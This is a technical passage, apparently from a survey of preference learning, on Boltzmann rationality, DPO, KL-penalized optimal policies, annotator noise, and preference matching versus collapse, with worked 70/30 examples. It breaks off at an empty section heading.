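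Real tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that receives the current situation together with 1,000 random numbers. Each draw of the numbers gives a different policy. The training objective favoured high scores and variety across policies. They then sampled 50,000 policies, ran them, and trained a second network on the results to predict each next action from the earlier ones. This method requires knowing the reward function but uses no human data.

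They tested the model by having it predict players' next actions in recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each episode lasted about three minutes. In all three kitchen layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than random guessing. The new model did almost as well as an imitation model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen.

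Part of that advantage comes from how often the players did nothing. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model can score well just by predicting that people will stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, Boltzmann rationality did better, though still worse than the other two models. A version of their own model with no information about the reward had done well on the full data but predicted poorly without the "stay" actions, so knowing what the players wanted did help prediction.

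Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from behaviour alone. This conclusion is too strong, because a rule can predict individual actions badly and still rank the options correctly. They also left reward learning to future work.

Cundy and Filan tested whether a better model of habits helps infer what people want. They assumed that people choose between familiar routines as well as single steps. Someone crossing a city may consider walking or taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, and an observer who overlooks this could conclude that the person enjoys taxis. Their data came from Wikispeedia, a game in which players navigate from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Including routines made the model much better at guessing which article a player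 was trying to reach.

### Can behaviour alone separate values from mistakes?

Both models need prior knowledge of either the reward or the kind of habit to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough to learn both a person's values and their mistakes without further assumptions.

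In the best case, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. A planner is any function that turns a reward function into behaviour, so the person's planner includes all of their skill and bias. The observer is looking for the true pair of planner and reward function, but it can only test whether a planner, given a reward function, produces the person's behaviour.

Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces that behaviour. So for any policy an AI system might follow, some reward function fits all the observations and makes the policy's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

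Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any pair that fits can be run to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour:

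- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails perfectly.

Simplicity also does not distinguish a sensible explanation of a person's choices from one in which the person has the opposite values and pursues them in the opposite way. Under the logit rule, reversing the signs of both the precision and the rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged. Annotators who choose A 70% of the time may have a precision of 1 and value A more by 0.85, or a precision of −1 and value B more by 0.85.

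As the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They point out that it has to specify the strength of each bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to define what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the "fixed script" is simpler than the sensible explanation. If people really do pursue goals with a flawed planner, the sensible explanation may be long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The fixed script would then have to contain that whole explanation, which would make it slightly longer. This reply does little against the mirror image, which differs from the sensible explanation by two minus signs. Such a small difference in length is a poor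 basis for deciding whether someone wants A or B.

A more practical response is to accept the result and add assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The mirror-image person also plans consistently, so the paper further assumes either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In simulations, a method that started from a rational planner and then adjusted it earned about 86% of the available reward, compared with about 3% without that starting point.

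Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that because people often agree when they judge one another's aims, they must share "normative assumptions", which they did not get from observation. A positive precision is one such assumption. When developers fix the precision at 1, they assume that annotators mostly choose what they value, and no number of comparisons could confirm that assumption.

Knowing a person's bias can even help us infer their reward. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole regardless of where the larger reward is, while an optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, revealing its location.

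### People who change

The assumption that a person always plans in the same way is questionable. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that human feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice can only judge others' attempts. A doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than a smartphone user. People also learn, get tired and lose interest while giving feedback.

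Their position paper lists open questions but does not measure how much damage the simple model does. They acknowledge that researchers use the model mainly because it makes learning tractable, and that more realistic models would probably make learning harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites their criticism but describes the Boltzmann model as useful in practice.

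*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) mathematically analyzes the case where a person's choices change as they discover what they like. In its example, a service recommends films to a viewer who is still learning their own tastes. The viewer finds out how much they enjoyed each film, but the service observes only which films they chose. How much the service can learn about the viewer's preferences depends on how the viewer learns.

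One kind of viewer is a "no-regret" learner. Regret is the total enjoyment the viewer would have had from always choosing the best option, minus what they actually had, and a no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The service can find this viewer's favourite kind of film by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. The total loss from these guesses is at most the viewer's regret plus 1. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much the viewer values each option. Someone who has settled on thrillers makes the same choices whether they find comedies almost as good or unbearable.

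The other kind of viewer follows the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of their own enjoyment that become accurate over time. Because their choices stay partly random, this viewer never stops choosing comedies altogether, and how often they choose one depends on how much less they enjoy comedies. The service can therefore work out the values from these frequencies, and its average error shrinks towards zero as the early, ill-informed choices become a smaller share of the total.

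The result for Boltzmann viewers requires their precision to be constant and known to the service, so it does not cover an annotator whose judgments become steadier with practice.

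## The rationality built into policy optimization

A reward function gives each answer a score but doesn't determine how often the policy should give that answer. The training objective does, so it contains its own rationality model. The KL coefficient τ sets the precision of this model, which is how strongly the policy favors higher-scoring answers.

### Maximizing reward alone

The simplest objective is to maximize the policy's expected reward, Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), with no penalty. The expected reward is an average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, which makes it a perfect maximizer with infinite precision.

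Such a policy depends only on which answer scores highest. In the 70/30 example it always gives A, and would do so whether the fitted gap were 0.01 or 85. Misjudging the annotators' precision does no harm, because rescaling the rewards leaves their order unchanged. But if sampling error made B score 0.01 higher than A, the policy would always give B.

### The penalized optimum

With the KL penalty restored, the objective for a single prompt (leaving x out of the notation) is

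Σ π(y) · r(y) − τ Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a multiplier μ. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − τ log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − τ − μ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,  where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

To confirm that this is the maximum, we can substitute π* back into the objective. The score of any policy π is then τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). The divergence is never negative, so no policy scores above τ log Z, and only π* reaches it. In the 70/30 example with an even reference and τ = 1, Z is 0.5 × 7/3 + 0.5 = 5/3, so log Z is 0.51, the best score in the first section's table.

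If the reference policy gives every answer equally often, π* is the logit rule with precision 1/τ. For any other reference, the odds between two answers are easier to read:

log[π*(A) / π*(B)] = log[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / τ

The policy starts from the reference policy's odds and shifts them in proportion to the reward gap, which makes it a quantal response with a prior. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio et al., 2022) calls a policy "soft-optimal" if it maximizes expected value plus an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to using a uniform prior. The paper calls a non-uniform prior a "magnet".

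The same formula appears in the economic theory of rational inattention, which treats attention as a limited resource. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses it to describe annotators. The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to how often they would pick it on average, multiplied by the exponential of the ratio of its payoff to the information cost, which corresponds to τ. However, a person's average tendencies result from their own optimization, while a language model's reference policy comes from earlier training.

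The prior also avoids the duplicate-bus problem. If the reference chooses the car half the time and each colour of bus a quarter of the time, and all three have equal rewards, the policy keeps those probabilities. Similarly, a reference model already divides an answer's probability among its possible wordings, so adding a paraphrase need not give the answer extra weight. An entropy bonus reintroduces the problem because its prior counts each wording separately.

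The prior's influence depends on τ. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives A when annotators prefer A 70% of the time, which makes the fitted gap 0.85.

| How often the reference gives A | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 98% |

The policy reproduces the annotators' split in only one cell, where the reference is even and τ = 1. Preference matching, covered in the next section, aims for this match. With the same τ but a reference that rarely gives A, the policy gives B about four times in five, although most annotators prefer A. If the reference never gives an answer, the policy never gives it either, however high its reward.

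### Direct preference optimization

DPO skips the separate reward model but keeps both rules of choice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it by solving the closed form above for the reward:

r(y) = τ log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + τ log Z

This turns any policy that gives every answer some probability into the reward function for which it would be optimal. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model, with w for the winning answer and l for the losing one, gives

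P(w preferred to l) = σ(τ log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − τ log[π(l) / π_ref(l)])

The developer then adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, as in ordinary reward fitting.

Here the logistic function σ is the assumption about annotators, with their precision fixed at 1. The expression inside it comes from the penalized optimum, with precision 1/τ. In the 70/30 example the expression must equal 0.85, so the policy's log odds must move by 0.85/τ from the reference's, exactly as they do when a developer fits a reward first. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the general result, where p is the share of annotators who prefer A:

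π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/τ)

At τ = 0.1, DPO raises the annotators' 7:3 odds to the tenth power. The exponent 1/τ measures how far the policy's rule departs from the annotators' rule, and DPO does not remove it. If every annotator prefers A, the odds are infinite for any τ, a problem discussed in a later section on training methods.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that DPO's one coefficient combines two quantities. It equals the KL coefficient multiplied by the annotators' precision, β, which is the inverse of their noise scale. A DPO coefficient of 0.1 could mean a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a precision of 1, or a KL coefficient of 0.05, in units of true utility, and a precision of 2.

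Real training may also stop short of the policy given by the formula. In theory, a smaller coefficient lets the policy move further from the reference, but the coefficient also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller one weakens each training step. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The divergence from the reference was 0.54 per token at a coefficient of 0.01 and rose to 0.83 at 0.002, as the theory predicts. It fell at still smaller coefficients, and at 0.0005 the policy hardly moved. Adaptive optimizers, which rescale the steps, partly hide the effect.

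Broader evidence also shows a gap between the ideal policy and the trained one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most state-of-the-art trained models give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one for fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. Even a perfect optimizer can be expected to misrank some pairs, as the 21% in the table shows, but the models fell well short of the accuracy it would have reached. The paper attributes this shortfall to the DPO objective, which is poor at correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

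### Effective precision

So far the annotators' precision has been 1, as the standard formula assumes. Suppose instead that they choose according to a true utility u with precision β, so that A wins with probability σ(β[u(A) − u(B)]). The developer fits σ(r(A) − r(B)). The two agree on every pair if and only if

r(y) = β · u(y) + c

where c is a constant for the prompt. Xing proves that this is the only exact fit, provided that the comparisons link all the answers together. The reward model has absorbed the annotators' precision as a change of scale. Substituting the fitted reward into the penalized optimum, where c cancels, gives

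π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((β/τ) · u(y))

The policy follows people's utilities with precision β/τ, which we call its effective precision. The developer chooses τ, but β is a property of the annotators, and we cannot separate it from the size of the utility gaps using the comparisons alone.

Noisier annotators therefore produce a more cautious policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example from its simulations, in which halving the precision of labellers who judge a pair correctly 90% of the time reduces their accuracy to 75%. If the reference policy gives the better answer only 10% of the time and τ is 0.5, the more precise labellers produce a policy that gives the better answer 90% of the time, while the noisier ones produce a policy that gives it 50% of the time. The second policy is more cautious even though the true utilities are identical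 and nobody chose to make it so.

Because noisy labels deserve less trust, this caution is reasonable while data are scarce. Xing shows that the information in a label about the reward grows with the square of the precision, so annotators who are half as precise must supply about four times as many labels. With enough labels, the developer will know the fitted reward almost exactly, but the policy will be just as cautious, because its caution depends on how erratic individual judgments are, not on how uncertain the developer is about the average.

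A developer could cancel the effect by halving τ whenever the precision β halves. Someone who tries several values of τ and keeps the policy that performs best may do this without measuring β. The adjustment works only if the noise is the same everywhere.

### Uneven noise, uneven caution

Annotators differ in how carefully they work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models this with a separate precision for each annotator, equal to 1 for someone fully committed and 0 for someone who labels at random. Suppose half of a pool is committed and half labels at random. If the committed annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, the whole pool chooses A 70% of the time, and the fitted reward gap is 0.85 instead of the 2.2 that the committed annotators alone would give. If B were so bad that the committed annotators never chose it, the pool would still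 choose it 25% of the time, and the fitted gap would be 1.1. At τ = 1, a policy with an even reference would then choose B 25% of the time.

Noise also varies by question, as the drug dose and the typo in the previous section showed. Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" if the answers are about equally good, and "hard because hidden" if an important difference is difficult to notice, as with the dose. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives the dangerous dose, which 45% of annotators chose, 12% of the time. It gives the answer with the typo, which 5% chose, about once in six trillion times. Lowering τ further would make the dangerous dose rarer, but it would also magnify every error in the reward model.

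When two answers really are close, staying near the reference policy does little harm on that pair. Chen and colleagues tested the effect on the rest of the policy. They trained a translation model with DPO on pairs of the best and worst of 32 candidate translations, ranked by an automatic metric. When they added pairs with almost identical scores, the policy stayed closer to the reference, as the formula predicts for a 50/50 split, but translation quality was lower at nearly every level of divergence. On a summarization task, where only about 15% of the pairs were near-ties, the pull towards the reference was weaker.

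Uneven precision can reverse a ranking. Suppose developers compare each pair of three answers equally often. A beats B 55% of the time and beats C 55% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A wins a majority against both other answers, but the Bradley–Terry model here ranks answers by total wins, and B has more. B's fitted reward is 0.36 higher than A's. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the optimized policy gives B about 37 times as often as A. Xing constructs a similar case in which the majority of annotators is correct on every pair, but their precision is much higher when comparing B with C than when comparing A with C.

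Choices of this kind violate the product rule, under which the log odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, sum to zero. In people's votes between language models on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, Xing found loops whose sums differed from zero by more than sampling noise could explain. Voters with different tastes could produce the same pattern, so this does not show that attention is the cause. More direct evidence comes from a dataset of perceptual judgments, in which the steepness of choice curves varied sixfold across people.

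### Greedy decoding and regret at temperature zero

A trained policy is a set of probabilities, and the developer still has to choose how to draw answers from it. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model produces the most probable next word at every step. Lowering the sampling temperature shifts probability toward the most likely words, and greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature goes to zero. On a summarization task, Rafailov and colleagues found that at temperature zero, summaries from DPO won about 61% of comparisons with human-written ones, against 57% for the standard two-step method.

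Greedy decoding makes the policy deterministic, but the policy still does not perfectly maximize reward. Greedy decoding approximates selecting the policy's most probable whole answer, which is the one with the highest value of r(y) + τ log π_ref(y). Lowering the sampling temperature strengthens the influence of both the reward and the reference policy, whereas lowering τ strengthens only that of the reward. In the table row where the reference policy gives A 10% of the time, the policy trained at τ = 1 gives A 21% of the time when sampled and never when decoded greedily. A becomes the more probable answer only when τ is below about 0.39.

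Selecting the answer that the reward model scores highest is a different procedure. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyzes how quickly this selection becomes reliable as training data increase. ("Greedy" here means optimizing the current reward estimate without deliberate exploration.) Kang defines temperature-zero regret as the true reward of the best answer minus the true reward of the answer that the fitted reward scores highest. The usual measure, KL-regularized regret, is τ times the divergence between the learned policy and the ideal penalized policy, so it reaches zero only when every probability is correct.

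The two can behave differently because learning which answer is better takes far less data than learning how much better it is. In the 70/30 example, the chance that most of 25 comparisons favour B is under 2%, so the fitted reward almost certainly ranks A higher. The fitted gap, however, still has a standard error of about 0.44, which is about half the true gap.

Kang proves that, with a fixed set of n comparisons, expected temperature-zero regret shrinks exponentially in n, while the known rate for KL-regularized regret is 1/n. When the policy keeps collecting comparisons as it learns, total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed bound, while the existing guarantee for KL-regularized regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. In simulations with six possible answers, the top choice was right in almost all cases well before the hundredth round.

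These results depend on the strong assumptions that annotators follow the logistic rule and that the best answer to every prompt beats all the others by some minimum margin. Kang's simulation code rejected 46 random problems before it found one with a margin of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. Such a margin is even less plausible for a language model, which can word its best answer in many equally good ways. If two wordings tie, mistaking one for the other does no harm, but the proof no longer applies.

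Where the assumptions hold, temperature-zero selection picks the same answer for any uniform positive β, although a lower β requires more comparisons to identify that answer. It does not reduce the harm from noise that reverses the ranking, as in the example with three answers.

Whether the randomness of a penalized policy counts as a loss depends on the standard of comparison. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares both two-step training and DPO with a perfect maximizer of the true reward. By that standard, even with unlimited data, both methods have an extra loss of at most about τ times the divergence between the perfect maximizer and the reference. In the 70/30 example at τ = 1, that limit is 0.69 and the actual loss is 0.25. Reducing τ lowers the limit, but in the paper's bounds for DPO it also increases the error from limited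 data. Under KL-regularized regret, the same randomness is part of the target, so it does not count as a loss.

### Self-play and quantal response equilibrium

When two policies train against each other in a two-player zero-sum game, they form a logit quantal response equilibrium if each is soft-optimal against the other. The equilibrium's precision is 1/α, where α is the weight of the entropy bonus. Sokota and colleagues prove that a suitable training rule approaches this equilibrium exponentially fast. The rule penalizes each player's distance from a fixed reference policy, called the magnet, and separately from the player's current policy. If the magnet is not uniform, the players converge to an equilibrium in which it acts as a prior.

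Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a closely related rule with an entropy bonus of weight α and a KL penalty of weight κ for leaving the current policy. Writing Q(a) for the expected payoff of action a, each update sets

π_new(a) ∝ exp([Q(a) + κ log π(a)] / (α + κ))

At equilibrium the new policy equals the old one, so when we take logarithms, the κ terms on the two sides cancel and leave π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α). The KL penalty therefore slows the updates without changing the policy they lead to. In language-model training, the penalty does change the final policy because the reference policy stays fixed.

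Those slower steps are still necessary. For games with a payoff matrix R, Ota and colleagues prove that policies starting near the equilibrium converge to it if α(α + 2κ) is greater than a quarter of the squared norm of R. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, the condition is α(α + 2κ) > 1. With κ = 1, the policies converged at α = 0.5 and kept oscillating at α = 0.3. Convergence also holds for turn-based games of limited length.

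They then trained agents on five board games, including 9×9 Go and Othello, with α = 0.03. On average, the agents reached a 50% win rate against a fixed opponent with a quarter of the simulated moves that the strongest competing method needed. Without the entropy bonus, performance fell in all five games. Although randomness helped the agents learn, the developers removed it for these tests by setting the finished agents' temperature to zero, because they wanted the best move.

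Calandriello and colleagues apply self-play to preferences, replacing the reward with an answer's win rate against the policy's own answers. The fixed point is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(win rate of y / τ). This is a quantal response equilibrium with a prior and a form of Nash learning from human feedback, which a later section discusses. In the 70/30 example, the two answers' win rates differ by 0.2 whatever the policy. With an even reference, the policy produces A 55% of the time at τ = 1 and 88% at τ = 0.1, compared with 70% and 99.98% under the Bradley–Terry reward.

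## Should a policy reproduce the randomness in human choices?

In the 70/30 example, the fitted reward gap is 0.85 whether all annotators want A but pick B by mistake 30% of the time, or 30% of them want B, so the gap gives the policy no information about which is the case.

Asking each annotator the same question twice would help distinguish random errors from differences in taste, because only annotators who err at random would sometimes change their answers. But it would not distinguish a difference in taste from a mistake that an annotator makes every time.

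Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite trained annotators' 37% disagreement rate as a sign that human preferences are diverse. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, also cite 37%, for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons, but add that much of the disagreement is probably random noise. Both groups trained their models on versions of HH-RLHF.

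Slocum and colleagues also point to indifference as a source of randomness. A person who doesn't care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence will pick each about half the time, without making a mistake or disagreeing with anyone.

### The case for each policy

The argument for maximizing, which means always giving A, has three premises:

- Annotators all want the same answer.
- Their mistakes are independent and less common than their correct choices, so the majority is right.
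- The policy should give people what they want, and has no reason to copy their mistakes.

The argument for matching, which means giving A 70% of the time, starts from different ones:

- The annotators who chose B want B.
- The policy cannot tell which kind of user it is answering.
- In that case, it should give each answer in proportion to the number of people who want it.

The argument for proportion is the weakest of these. If 70% of users want A and 30% want B, a policy that always gives A satisfies 70% of them. A policy that gives A at random 70% of the time and B otherwise satisfies only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Matching therefore needs a justification other than satisfying as many users as possible. One is fairness to the 30%, who would otherwise never get the answer they want. Another is the worry, raised by Slocum and colleagues, that a language model that always gives the majority's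 view will reinforce that view in society.

Xiao and colleagues give the more practical case of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90/10 or 20/80. That is a good reason for a model to know the proportions, but it hardly justifies drawing the model's answer at random, because the chain would learn more from a single answer that stated the split.

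### A fact, a taste and a danger

Matching does badly on factual questions. If 30% of annotators had picked the outdated name in the earlier example about South Africa's president, a matching policy would name the wrong president 30% of the time. Maximizing removes the error if the majority is right, but when most people share a misconception, a maximizing policy gives the wrong answer every time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a similar effect in models' own answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where taking the most frequent of 16 sampled answers was less accurate than using one greedy answer.

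Variety can also help when a problem has one correct answer but several possible approaches. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve, where 40% of the preferred solutions use coordinates and 60% use classical constructions. A policy that uses coordinates 40% of the time has a 92% chance of trying them at least once in five attempts. With τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the usual objective reduces the 40% to 1.7%, and the chance falls to about 8%. The benefit of variety here depends on having some way to recognize the correct solution among the attempts.

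Matching is most attractive for matters of taste. If slightly more annotators like coffee than tea, a maximizing policy asked to suggest a drink always says coffee. This harms nobody in a single conversation, but always giving the most popular answer across millions of conversations can change how people write and talk. Slocum and colleagues cite evidence that words ChatGPT favours became far more common in academic papers after its release. Even for a question like which drink to suggest, a policy can often do better than matching by naming both drinks.

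For a safety-critical request, matching can be dangerous whether annotators disagree because some made mistakes or because they want different things. In the earlier medical example, 45% of annotators overlooked a dangerous dose, so a matching policy would recommend it 45% of the time. If instead 5% of annotators really want instructions for making a poison, a matching policy would supply them in one reply out of 20. Their preference is genuine, but it doesn't entitle them to a proportional share of the answers, because other people would bear the harm.

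Xiao and colleagues accept much of this. They ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion or preference. The disagreement is therefore about prompts that involve taste or opinion, and about who decides which prompts those are.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call a policy "preference matching" if it gives each answer the probability that the fitted rewards imply:

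π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

This is the logit rule with a precision of 1, applied to every possible answer y′, so with only two answers it reproduces the annotators' split. They call the opposite extreme, in which training almost eliminates the minority's answer, "preference collapse".

If annotators split 51/49 between two answers, a perfect reward model scores the majority's answer only 0.04 higher, but a policy that maximizes reward alone gives that answer every time. More annotators or a better reward model would not change this, since the reward model already captures the exact split.

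With a KL penalty, a small τ can cause collapse. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of τ at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the annotators' odds to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability. At τ = 0.1, an 80/20 split among annotators leaves the minority's answer with about one chance in a million. At τ = 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

The reference policy can also cause collapse, because an answer that it almost never gives stays rare unless τ is small. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers, the reference policy made one answer vastly more probable than the other in most pairs, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length is partly responsible. A text's probability is the product of one probability for each token (a word or part of a word), so a long answer is usually far less probable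 than a short one. But if length explains the imbalance, the imbalance is weak evidence that the model ignores minority opinions, because a long answer and a short one may express the same opinion.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing expected reward and lists a strong KL penalty among the common remedies. The closed-form policy partly supports both views. A weak penalty lets the highest-reward answer dominate, while a strong one pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which does not match the split in the annotators' choices.

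### A regularizer that matches

Xiao and colleagues asked what should replace the KL penalty if the goal is to match. For a single prompt, write πᵢ for the probability of answer i and rᵢ for its reward, and add an unknown function R of the probability:

maximize  Σ πᵢ · [rᵢ + R(πᵢ)]

The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a multiplier μ. Setting the derivative for each πᵢ to zero gives

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ · R′(πᵢ) − μ = 0

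A matching policy has πᵢ = exp(rᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials, so rᵢ = log πᵢ + log Z. Substituting this for rᵢ leaves

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + c

where c is the same for every answer. The right choice of rewards can make π any number between 0 and 1, so the equation has to hold for all of them. Its left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

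R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants don't affect which policy is best. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and C₂/π always averages to C₂ times the number of answers. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy, −Σ π log π. A policy therefore matches if it maximizes expected reward plus entropy, with the entropy weighted by exactly 1.

The KL penalty corresponds to

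R(π) = −τ log π + τ log π_ref

The first term is right only if τ = 1. The second term varies between answers unless the reference policy gives every answer the same probability. Standard RLHF meets neither condition in practice.

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy but separate the two terms, with a weight α on entropy and another weight, γ, on staying close to the reference. In the notation used earlier, where p is the share of annotators who prefer A, the best policy has the odds

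π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]^(γ/α) · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

Standard RLHF is the special case in which both weights equal τ. Suppose the reference gives A only 1% of the time although 70% of annotators prefer it. With both weights at 1, the policy gives A 2.3% of the time. Lowering γ to 0.1 and leaving α at 1 raises this to 60%. In the paper's training runs, however, the best results came with α between the standard value and 1. The paper suggests that noise in the data may be one reason, because favouring the majority then cancels out errors, as a vote does.

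### The 2024 experiment

The entropy term alone produced unreadable text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable words. For OPT-1.3B, a small language model, perplexity was about 2,344 with the entropy term and about 7 with the KL penalty. They attribute the unreadable text to nearly all possible strings of tokens being meaningless.

OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If only one of them made sense and the rest had equal rewards, the sensible one would need a reward about 108 higher to receive half the probability. In a choice between two strings, a gap of only 4.6 produces a 99% preference. The independence of irrelevant alternatives causes this problem, as it did with the painted buses, but on a much larger scale.

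Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only where the reference policy's probability was above a threshold, and kept a KL penalty elsewhere. To measure how closely the policy matched the reward model, they sampled two answers to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the two answers and the reward model's. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

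The policies were still far from matching. If the reward model's split is 70/30, even a policy that always gives the minority's answer has a divergence of only 1.20. The OPT result also comes from τ = 0.1, and dividing the fitted rewards by τ made the target split much sharper than the annotators' own. At τ = 1, OPT's divergence fell from 1.17 to 0.89.

The method also did not make the models' answers more varied. The Llama model's entropy fell from 1.05 under standard training to 0.79 with the method, while its average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. The experiment shows that changing the penalty can bring a small model closer to its reward model's preferences, but it gives no evidence that users saw a wider range of views.

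### Matching through a game

In Nash learning from human feedback, two policies compete, and each answer's payoff depends on how often annotators would prefer it to the opponent's answer. Such games often have mixed equilibria, but under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer the highest-reward answer to any other more than half the time. Without a regularization penalty, the equilibrium policy therefore gives that answer every time and doesn't reproduce the randomness in annotators' choices.

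Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether a different payoff could produce matching. They proved that none can under these conditions:

- The payoff is a fixed number C when both policies give the same answer.
- For two different answers, the payoff is a smooth function f of the ratio of their target probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this ratio equals the annotators' odds, so comparisons reveal it.
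- Neither C nor f depends on the target policy or on n, the number of possible answers.
- The target policy is always the only equilibrium.

The proof uses the fact that, in a unique equilibrium where every answer has some probability, the policy's average payoff must be the same against every reply. For this to hold whatever the target probabilities are, f must have the form f(x) = a/x + b. The average payoff against reply j is then

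b + [C + (n − 1)a − b] · πⱼ

This is the same for every j only if b = C + (n − 1)a. None of these constants may depend on n, so a must be zero and b must equal C. Every pairing then has the same payoff, so every policy is an equilibrium and the target is no longer unique.

Matching the target probabilities becomes possible if the payoffs can depend on n, the number of possible answers. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, with targets of 70% and 30%. Let the payoff be 1 when the policy's answer is the same as the reply it is compared with, −3/7 when the policy gives A and the reply is B, and −7/3 when the policy gives B and the reply is A. A policy that gives A 70% of the time averages zero against either reply, and any other policy averages less than zero against one of them. With three possible answers, the payoff for identical answers would have to rise to 2. For a language model, n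 is enormous and nobody knows its value.

The theorem does not cover games with a penalty, where matching is again possible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotators' log-odds equal the difference in reward between the two answers. If the payoff is these log-odds, the opponent's choice does not affect which answers are best. Adding an entropy bonus of weight 1 then gives the objective that Xiao and colleagues derived, with the same practical difficulties. Shi and colleagues leave open what happens when f is continuous but not smooth, and how to define matching when people's choices violate the Bradley–Terry model.

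### How much variety training removes

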